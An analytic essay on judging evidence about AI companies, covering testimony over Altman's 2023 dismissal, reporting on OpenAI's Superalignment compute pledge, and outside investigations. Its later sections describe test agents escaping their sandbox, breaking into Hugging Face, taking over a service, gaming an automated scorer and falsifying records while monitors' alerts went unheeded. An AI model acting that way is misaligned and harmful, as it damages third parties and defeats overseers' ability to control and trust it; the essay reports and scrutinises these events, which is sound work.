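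OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, pursued a less flattering explanation. She asked about Toner's former association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and through it with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. When she asked about a proposed merger, Sutskever testified that the board had held a call with Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after the dismissal about combining the companies and letting Anthropic take over the leadership. He said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the director most in favour.

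He was on the call, so he is a good witness to what people said there. He did not know which side had approached the other, and he said practical obstacles had ended the talks very quickly. The talks are weak evidence of why the board had dismissed Altman the day before. Directors who had wanted to help Anthropic all along would have welcomed a merger, but so might directors who suddenly had to rescue a company whose executives were predicting its collapse.

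The board's original description of its process as "deliberative" has held up worst. Toner said the directors had discussed the matter intensively for several weeks and told almost nobody, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. That may be true, but they seem to have spent the time talking among themselves. As far as Sutskever knew, nobody spoke to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed in the memo as a witness, and he recalled no discussion of interviewing others. He blamed the haste on the directors' inexperience. Secrecy could have been a good reason not to question employees, but Sutskever did not give that reason when Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named.

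### What oaths, questions and documents added

Before the lawsuit, the public did not know how much of the case against Altman had come through Murati. Toner had mentioned screenshots from executives on a podcast, but the host could not demand to see them and ask where each one came from. Eddy could ask Sutskever because she had the memo and he was under oath. She wanted to discredit the old board, but her questions would have been just as useful to a neutral historian.

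The oath probably mattered most for Murati. Toner had complained that the executives later minimised what they had told the board, and Transformer took this to refer at least partly to Murati. Murati did not minimise it under oath, where she said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). By then she ran a competing company, as Futurism's *Under Oath* notes, so she no longer depended on Altman and had some reason to want him to look bad. But lying would have been risky because the other side could check her testimony against messages from 2023.

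Compelled documents also limit what witnesses can plausibly claim. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from the days of Altman's removal in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." Zilis wrote to Altman after his dismissal, "I have no idea what's going on", which is good evidence that she had no first-hand knowledge of the decision.

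Even so, Molo did not get all the information he wanted. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, limited the deposition to seven hours and instructed Sutskever not to put a value on his OpenAI shares. The jury heard the figure only seven months later. Agnolucci also had the memo about Brockman, which Molo had never seen. She said Molo's side had not asked for it, and Molo said the deposition should stay open until he got it.

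The parties' lawyers also chose what to ask witnesses. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest and had abandoned OpenAI's mission, while OpenAI argued, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Nobody in the courtroom represented the directors who had removed Altman. Musk's lawyer Molo could use their complaints about Altman but didn't need to defend their methods.

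As a result, some of the questioning did little to establish what happened in 2023. The Mendocino Voice reports that when Molo asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy", Altman replied, "I think so." Almost no answer to that question could be proved false. OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. According to PBS, Musk objected to simple questions that he thought were "designed to trick me". The judge then made him answer one that did have a straightforward answer, which was whether OpenAI was founded as a non-profit.

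Witnesses had also had more than two years to settle on their accounts. Toner's testimony closely matched her podcast interview, which shows that she was consistent but does not confirm what she said. Zilis's answers in court sometimes differed from those in her deposition. Robertson and colleagues report that she recalled messages she had earlier said she did not recall, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. Shown another text, she said that she could see it but that it was "not in my neurons". That answer was helpful because it separated what she remembered from what she had just read. A witness who has studied an exhibit can easily lose that distinction, and then her agreement with the exhibit no longer independently supports it.

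The jury had to decide Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, so its verdict could not establish whether the directors had been right about Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial would come down to "who the jurors are going to believe". Jurors can find a witness believable overall and still be wrong about one conversation, as happened to the senators who found John Dean's memory impressive.

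Most people know sworn testimony only from news reports, which can misstate it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever collected evidence against Altman for about a year. In his deposition, Sutskever said only that he had *considered* Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected screenshots when the directors asked for them. Bloomberg's account of his testimony in court is closer to the deposition. But the same Bloomberg article says Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, while Khaleej Times says she accused Altman. Khaleej Times is almost certainly correct, since the rest of her testimony was about Altman.

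## How reporters test what insiders tell them

Reporters can garble testimony, but they also learn a great deal about AI companies that no court has asked about. They compare what a source says with other people's accounts, any documents they can get and the company's reply, because they cannot put the source under oath or force the company to hand over its emails. Process tracing, a method used by political scientists, helps to show how much such checks are worth. To test an explanation of a single event, researchers ask what traces it should have left if it were true and how likely those traces would be if it were false, and then look for the traces.

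### Hoop tests and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave two of these tests their usual names in the 1990s. In a hoop test, reporters look for evidence that must exist if the claim is true, so a claim that fails is probably false. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. Finding it nearly proves the claim, but many true claims leave no such evidence.

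Suppose an insider says that executives at the imaginary AI company approved a launch on a Tuesday, before the test results were in. If she is right, some tests must still have been unfinished then, and the company's computer logs should show this. Checking the logs is a hoop test. An email in which an executive wrote "go ahead, we'll look at the results later" would be a smoking gun. The table gives invented probabilities for both kinds of evidence and the resulting likelihood ratios.

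| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tests on Tuesday (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| The executive's email (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |

An outsider who starts at 50% would rise only to about 61% on learning that tests were unfinished, because tests often run for weeks whatever the executives decide. If the logs showed that every test had ended the week before, the outsider would drop to 11%. The email would raise the 50% to 94%, but its absence would lower it only to 42%, since executives often give approval verbally.

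The last column assumes that someone has searched the place where the evidence would be. A reporter who has never seen the company's email can't conclude much from not having the executive's message. Most reporting on AI companies is done without such access, so it can support a claim much more easily than it can rule one out.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

Reporters have returned several times to the claim that OpenAI's Superalignment team did not receive the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of 5 July, contains the promise and lists the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, as its authors.

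The announcement describes the 20% pledge in two ways. Near the top, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", so a reader would think the computing power was for the team. Further down, OpenAI says the 20% is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects "many teams to contribute", so a reader of that paragraph could think other teams might use some of the computing power.

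The share is also easy to misread. It was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of everything the company would own later, and the secured compute may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. Even Leike left out the date limit at the time, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports.

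OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The most detailed evidence comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), which Fortune published four days after Leike announced his resignation. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount, and listed several possibilities. The table shows what each would have given the team in its first year for every 100 chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The last row is the interpretation that OpenAI later gave.

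| Reading of the promise | Chips due to the team in its first year |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20 |
| 5% a year for four years | 5 |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 |
| 20% for safety work across the whole company | No fixed number |

### What the sources could know

In May 2024, Leike complained that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage. The claim that the team got far less than its promised share passes a hoop test, since the head of such a team would almost certainly complain at some point. But the complaint is only weak evidence for that claim, because AI researchers who are well supplied with chips usually want more.

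Kahn spoke to about six people "familiar with" the team's work, who all said it never got anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said they knew it was short because leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" computing power, which researchers could make between the regular budgets OpenAI set each quarter. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals. Members of the team would have experienced these refusals directly, but they would not necessarily have known the company's total computing power, which they needed to work out a percentage.

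The refusals are weak evidence on their own, because a team that already had its full fifth might also have been refused more. They are stronger evidence when combined with the sources' claim that the regular budget was small too. The team clearly had some chips, though, because it published experiments in December 2023.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quantified the shortfall in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

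This percentage is a share of a different total from the promised 20%. If OpenAI had, hypothetically, tripled its computing power since July 2023, 1% to 2% of the new total would equal 3% to 6% of the original. That is far below 20%, but it could reach the 5% that the team was due if OpenAI spread the promised computing power evenly over time. Kahn's sources don't rule this out either, because a team that received 5% would also have received nothing close to 20%.

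The strongest evidence that the company wasn't keeping its promise is an answer that Farrow and Marantz attribute to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. When Leike complained to her, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. An executive would be unlikely to say this about a promise the company was keeping. However, readers have only a report of the conversation. Leike talked to Farrow and Marantz under his own name and may well be their source for it, in which case the report depends on his memory of an argument he lost. A written message from Murati would be much stronger evidence.

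### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not reply to Kahn. OpenAI gave its first substantial answer that summer, after a group of senators wrote to ask whether it would honour the 20% commitment. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI answered yes. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, by then its chief strategy officer, wrote that it would continue to keep the promise over multiple years. The company added that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in public, promising "at least 20%" for company-wide safety work, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI* (2024). OpenAI did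 not say in its answer what share it had allocated so far.

The 2023 text supports only part of this. It mentions many teams, but reserves the 20% for superintelligence alignment and describes the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. "Safety efforts" is a much wider category. If OpenAI counted its work on abuse of ChatGPT towards the 20%, it would be including work that its published promise did not cover.

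The reply is still useful evidence about the team. OpenAI had the records and was under pressure from the Senate. If the team had received its promised fifth, the company could simply have said so, but it argued about what the promise meant instead. Farrow and Marantz also report that OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The passage that thezvi quotes includes no such denial of the 1% to 2% figure.

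It is therefore well established that the team never had anything near a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power during its roughly ten months. The figure of 1% to 2% is plausible but rests on four anonymous people's estimates. Reporters have not established that OpenAI broke the promise as written, since the four years run until July 2027 and other teams could in principle use the rest. That defence is weak, though, because the most generous reading requires OpenAI to provide a large share of the computing power near the end of the four years, and dissolving the team ensured that its members would never receive it. OpenAI has also not published figures showing who got the computing power instead.

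The reasons for the shortfall are the least certain part. Kahn's sources thought that when Sutskever stopped working after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them said the problems got worse then. A sixth disagreed, saying they had been there from the beginning. If so, the problems started while Sutskever was still at work, and his absence cannot be the whole explanation.

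### When several sources are one

How much stronger six sources are than one depends on how they know what they know. Suppose an employee tells a reporter that a team was refused its chips, and she is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. For an outsider who thought the claim 20% likely, her account raises the probability to 50%. If a second employee says the same, with the same ratio, and saw the refusal himself, the outsider can multiply the two ratios to get 16, which raises the probability to 80%. If he is only repeating what she told him, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability at 50%.

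A reader will often be unsure whether the second employee is speaking independently or repeating the first. Suppose each employee, speaking independently, would make the claim with 80% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false, and there is an even chance that the second just repeats the first. If the claim is true, the probability that both make it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, where 0.9 is the average of 1 (if the second repeats the first) and 0.8 (if not). If it is false, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The two accounts together are therefore six times as likely if the claim is true, which brings the outsider's probability that it is true to 60%. An even chance of copying removes most of the benefit of having a second source.

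Kahn's six sources might each have worked on the team and seen their own requests fail, or they might all have learned about the budget from Leike at the same meeting. Leike's posts had been public for days when the article appeared, as Goldman and Kahn had reported, so the sources could have read his version before giving theirs. Their disagreement about timing is reassuring, because people who had simply adopted a shared story would probably have agreed on when the problems began. Kahn helped his readers by including the source who disagreed.

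However careful each reporter was, neither can name their anonymous sources, so nobody outside the two publications can tell whether *The New Yorker*'s four people were among Fortune's six, or whether Leike was in either group. The public evidence may come from as many as 11 people or as few as six, in a team that had about 25 members at the end.

When other outlets repeat a claim, it can seem to have more sources than it does. Obsolete mentioned in 2025 that the team never got its computing power, citing Fortune and adding no evidence of its own. Tech Brew repeated the 1% to 2% figure from *The New Yorker* but left out that it came from four people. It also wrote that the team's share was on the oldest hardware, but the researcher had said only that most of it was. A reader who had seen all four articles might think the claim had been confirmed four times, but only two of them involved new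 interviews about it.

A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that this person could not work out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had delivered or who was doing the work. That remark is more informative than Obsolete's summary of Fortune's story. Anyone relying on OpenAI insiders to establish whether the company kept its commitments should allow that many of them may not have known.

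Anonymity has advantages too. Kahn's sources said they feared for their jobs, their shares or both, and they might have said nothing if they had to be named. Speaking anonymously, they described quarterly budgets and named the executive who refused them, details that people usually leave out of a resignation letter. Anonymous sources also still have something to lose by lying, because the reporter knows who they are and can ask a colleague the same question.

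### How The New Yorker handled its material

Farrow and Marantz used both interviews and documents. They conducted over 100 interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The documents included Sutskever's memos about Altman and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, made while he worked at OpenAI. Farrow later wrote online that the first meeting to finalize the article lasted nearly eight hours and that those present discussed every sentence.

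The article shows some of that care in how it describes its sources. It attributes "I can't change my personality", which Altman reportedly said when the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, to "people on the call", who heard him say it. Its account of how an argument between Altman and Amodei's sister Daniela ended comes from a "person briefed on the exchange", who probably wasn't there. "A person with direct knowledge of the situation" could be almost anyone. Altman had said only that he believed all the directors who joined after his return were briefed on the law firm's findings. This last source calls it an "outright lie" that they all were, but even if some were not, Altman could have been mistaken.

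Replies from the people accused mostly appear in brackets after the accusation. Altman says he does not remember denying that a contract contained a clause while Amodei read the clause aloud to him, and that he remembers the argument with Daniela differently. Saying he doesn't remember is not a denial, and it may be sincere or convenient. Readers can't tell from the brackets how much weight the reporters gave these replies.

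Documents made the strongest parts of the article possible, but they did not settle everything. Farrow and Marantz write that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's notes contain a smoking gun, and that both describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Such an accumulation is weaker evidence when the allegations are not independent, and Sutskever got much of his material from Murati. Amodei's notes are a better second source, because he left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the memos, and the two men were never close friends. He now runs OpenAI's main rival, but he did not when he took the notes.

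In one dispute, the documents contradict each other. When OpenAI was creating its "capped profit" company, Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the non-profit was getting too little. Notes from the time record him voting against the plan, but the official minutes, which OpenAI gave the magazine, record an abstention. OpenAI added that several employees remember him abstaining. According to the article, someone changed his vote, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer warned that a dissent might attract investigation.

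The minutes, usually the best evidence of a vote, don't help here because they would record an abstention whether he had abstained or someone had altered his vote (a likelihood ratio of 1). The notes favour the accusation, since a person who saw him abstain would have had little reason to write down a "no". How much they favour it depends on who took them and whether that person was in the room.

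The article drew few specific challenges. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, disputed its account of how Altman had left that firm. thezvi, who thinks badly of Altman, replied that Graham had misdescribed the article and had not contradicted it. But thezvi also thought some of the framing made ordinary behaviour look suspicious, and on one point, Altman's quarrel with Elon Musk, he believed Altman over his critics. This makes thezvi's verdict that the article was mostly fair somewhat more persuasive than it would be from someone who accepted every accusation.

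### Karen Hao's book and a mistake in it

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI and the AI industry's global effects. According to Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), she interviewed about 250 people, including about 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives.

According to a passage that Slashdot reproduces, a researcher told Hao that Sutskever had spoken at a meeting about building a bunker for the company's scientists before the release of artificial general intelligence. Two other sources confirmed that he "commonly mentioned" a bunker, but not necessarily that he did so at that meeting. Hao was right to report exactly what the two had confirmed, because witnesses can accurately recall what someone often said and still misremember a particular occasion, as John Dean's testimony showed.

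In the same passage, Hao cites "sources familiar with his thinking" to report that by mid-2023 Sutskever was losing faith that OpenAI could bear its responsibility with Altman as its leader. The sources could only have inferred this from what he said or how he behaved. Sutskever's deposition, taken after the book came out, confirmed that he had long thought of removing Altman. Hao's sources were therefore right about his doubts, but the deposition doesn't show whether they were right about his reasons.

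The book's best-known error concerns water use and is unrelated to insiders. In November 2025 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that Hao had overstated, by a factor of about 1,000, how much water a data centre that Google planned in Chile would use compared with local residents. The error came from confusing litres with cubic metres, and Hao acknowledged it.

The book's water figures and its claims about OpenAI went through different checks, so an error in the first doesn't show that the second can't be trusted. Masley could find the error because anyone can compare a water figure with public data, whereas no reader can check a remark at a private meeting that way. The error is therefore a reason to expect some undetected mistakes among the anonymous accounts as well, but not to think that a particular one is false.

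### A warning in an email

Reporters have stronger evidence when they can read what an insider wrote before the outcome was known. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

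The reporters saw messages containing the warning, so it cannot be a product of hindsight. It is less clear how much of the executives' answer the reporters read and how much the employees described to them. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who were well placed to notice new rules for their own work but could have missed a change elsewhere in the company. The word "ignored" in the headline is also a little too strong, since in the story the executives replied and refused.

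Frenkel and colleagues went to people outside the company to support their larger claim that OpenAI had a pattern of neglecting security. Independent security researchers had found flaws that let them view employees' internal communications, and said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Their evidence concerns a different kind of security from the monitoring of models. But because the researchers did not rely on the two employees for what they knew, their evidence makes the pattern considerably more believable than further complaints from the same office would.

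The article includes a standard assurance that information from anonymous sources is "newsworthy, credible" and gives readers real insight. It does not cover whether two sources learned something independently. Readers would learn more from a sentence such as "both employees said they had received the reply themselves," which a newspaper could often print without identifying anyone.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wrote on the same day, without additional evidence, that the headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the agents. The emails show that executives knew of a concern about monitoring, but not that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, or how many other warnings they received in the same months about problems that never occurred.

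### Depending on people who want to talk

A common objection to this reporting is that it depends on people who want to talk, as departure statements do. Contracts that discourage employees from talking make this selection bias worse. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024 that its agreements might be stifling even legally protected disclosures to regulators. Employees who spoke to reporters anyway were probably angrier, braver or richer than their colleagues.

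Reporters can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by approaching people who have not come forward. Hao's 90 interviews at one company must include many people Hao had to seek out. Farrow and Marantz write that "most of the people we spoke to" shared Sutskever's and Amodei's judgement of Altman, but this describes the people who agreed to talk and may not be true of most people who have worked with him.

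Executives and their friends also want to talk to reporters. According to *The New Yorker*, Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb and an ally of Altman's, passed criticism of OpenAI's board to the technology journalist Kara Swisher during the dispute of November 2023. The directors were saying almost nothing in public at the time, so anyone who followed the news that week heard much more from Altman's side than from the board's.

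The objection that insiders may be resentful is much stronger against their general verdicts than against the details they give. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained in June 2024 that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter about risk and secrecy without offering many specifics. Two weeks earlier, Kahn had published the quarterly budgets and the refused requests. His sources may have been as resentful as the signatories, but McGrew could have denied refusing the requests, and OpenAI could have published what the team received.

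## Outside investigators who are given access

Reporters see a company's internal records only when someone passes them on. Investigators invited by the company can see far more, but the company usually decides which records they get, how long they have access, and what they may publish. The best-documented example is the review of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

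On 26 August OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. The two organisations carried out one investigation together, so they should count as one source, even though news stories often mention both.

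Nothing required OpenAI to give outside investigators access or, as Platformer pointed out, to make so much detail public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and OpenAI reached its agreement with the investigators five days later. The pressure may have helped bring about the agreement, but the dates alone don't establish that.

### What the investigators could ask and see

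OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides then agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

The agreement excluded four questions from the investigation: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators therefore had no mandate to judge managers. They would not have criticised a manager's decision in their report even if it had been reckless, so the lack of criticism is not evidence that managers acted sensibly.

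The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They could not search the company's systems and had to ask for data. They interviewed nine researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

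The investigators' main evidence was a log of the agents' messages and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Main records | What the investigators concluded about them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message log arrived late on the last day | Too many gaps and too little time for confident conclusions |
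| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and the full message log | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | The records covered the vast majority of the relevant activity |

They discovered the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the log and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and could trace a quarter. It then searched for all the transcripts that mentioned the place where the agents left their messages. When the investigators drew a new sample of 100, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more.

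An investigator at the imaginary AI company could use the same method. If the company gave her files on ten launches, she could pick launches at random from its public announcements and check whether she had a file for each. She could then tell whether the company had given her a convenient selection, deliberately or not, but not whether a file was false.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught several errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They also found that the model's summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. The investigators' dates are probably more reliable than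 their descriptions of deception, because they checked their method of reconstructing times against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August and received its last redactions two days before publication. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had contained more than 100. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

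At the top of the report, the investigators state that, apart from any removals they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Under the agreement, this statement reflects their own opinion, so they could have withheld it if OpenAI had cut an awkward finding and refused to let them disclose the cut. The statement doesn't cover softer wording or questions outside the agreement.

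Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Any bias therefore probably favours OpenAI, which makes the report's unflattering findings more credible than its repeated thanks to the company. Even so, the public learned much more from the report than from the law firm's review of Altman's dismissal, of which OpenAI released only a summary.

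### Where the two reports differ

The main disagreement is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get those answers accepted. Their account also contradicts how the media had commonly described the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

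The investigators have the better evidence here, because they analysed what the agents wrote before and during the attack and quote some of it, while OpenAI quotes almost nothing. People seldom leave such a full record of their reasoning as they make decisions, although a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what caused its behaviour. OpenAI received several drafts of the investigators' report before publishing its own, so it probably knew their explanation and kept its version anyway. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, so they could not respond to it.

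The two reports also seem to conflict over whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs that are separate from those transcripts. Anyone who investigates a later incident will need to know which set of records to trust.

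Some of the numbers differ as well. The reports agree almost to the minute on when an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July, but the investigators count two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14. The two may have been the first of the 14. The investigators also cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, whereas OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. The creators' estimate would be too high if models had solved all the other tasks as intended, but they may have solved some of them another way.

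Forlini noticed that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. The outside investigators did not publish it either, but they report that the instructions clearly restricted the agents to one specified weakness in each target. It would therefore be hard to argue that the agents had misunderstood an ambiguous task.

The reports do not independently confirm each other where they agree, because both rely on OpenAI's records. OpenAI (2026) had also announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. Hugging Face's records are a better check. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials the agents had obtained, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face also says it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, the same day the agents' transcripts show them losing access.

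### The decisions people made

The investigators describe human decisions only in passing, so most of the evidence about those decisions comes from OpenAI. According to its report, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found a message board there too, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

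On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a service that supplied software to the research environment. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weakness the agents had used, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC, agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

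These claims about events are credible because they are specific and embarrassing, and the company had dated records to draw on. Axios also based its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on them.

They reveal much less about procedure and motive. OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although responders had found such a board on 27 June. Either nobody told those leaders, or they did not understand what they were told. OpenAI does not name the leaders in its account of these weeks, explain why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, or say who approved the restart.

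An outsider therefore can't tell whether the staff thought the activity was harmless, lacked the authority to stop it, or felt pressure to finish the tests. Frenkel and colleagues saw emails in which employees had warned about monitoring and executives reportedly insisted on testing quickly, which makes pressure plausible. But the emails are from an earlier exchange and don't show what anyone was thinking on 27 June. Readers now know what followed this alert, so to judge the staff fairly they would also need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

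The investigators could not fill these gaps. They saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt on 6 July. They interviewed researchers who were studying the incident, but did not ask the on-call staff why they had let the evaluation run.

OpenAI's changes to its procedures are indirect evidence about the old ones. It promises to clarify who may decide to pause an activity, which suggests this was unclear before. It also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the default seems to have been to continue.

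The company also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators could not test this claim because their agreement excluded the planned repairs. Even if it is right, an earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, because staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation run.

Robinson argued in his resignation essay that OpenAI guarantees periodic failures by fixing problems only after they emerge. OpenAI's own chronology supports his description in this case, since the company repaired one weakness, resumed testing and had another failure within about a day. But the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the company was not repairing a product it had already launched. One incident also cannot establish that such failures are inevitable. The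 reports are not a new test of Robinson's wider claim, because he had already included the attack among his examples. The investigators' agreement also kept them from addressing that claim.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Investigators who arrive after an incident have to reconstruct decisions like the one on 27 June. An embedded evaluator could be present when people make them. This is an assessor from an outside organisation who works inside an AI company, with access to its staff and systems. The role resembles participant observation, except that the observer's job is to assess the company.

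In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. In November Zarkesh, who had already left, said that Anthropic had admitted external evaluators. His remark is some evidence that Anthropic had begun to keep its promise, but it does not show who the evaluators were, what they could see or what they could publish.

Those terms determine what such a promise is worth. In an earlier arrangement, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A company has good reason to want that information, because it can fix the vulnerabilities, but less reason to want an outsider to record that a manager dismissed a warning.

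For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in previous outside evaluations. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. One advantage of regularly reviewing several companies, rather than reviewing a single incident, is that a company cannot wait to see whether an event makes it look good before deciding to invite investigators.

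To find out whether the hypothetical launch came before its test results, an embedded evaluator would have to attend the meeting where the launch was approved, or read the message approving it, and see when the results arrived. She would also need the right to publish which came first, perhaps after a delay to protect trade secrets. With access only to the model, she could measure how dangerous it was but would not learn who had approved the launch.

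### Whether the investigators are independent

METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies provide access and free use of their models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free model use during the Hugging Face investigation. This probably gives a company little influence, since the investigators needed it only to analyse that company's data. The prospect of another invitation is a stronger influence, and the one the investigators admitted considering.

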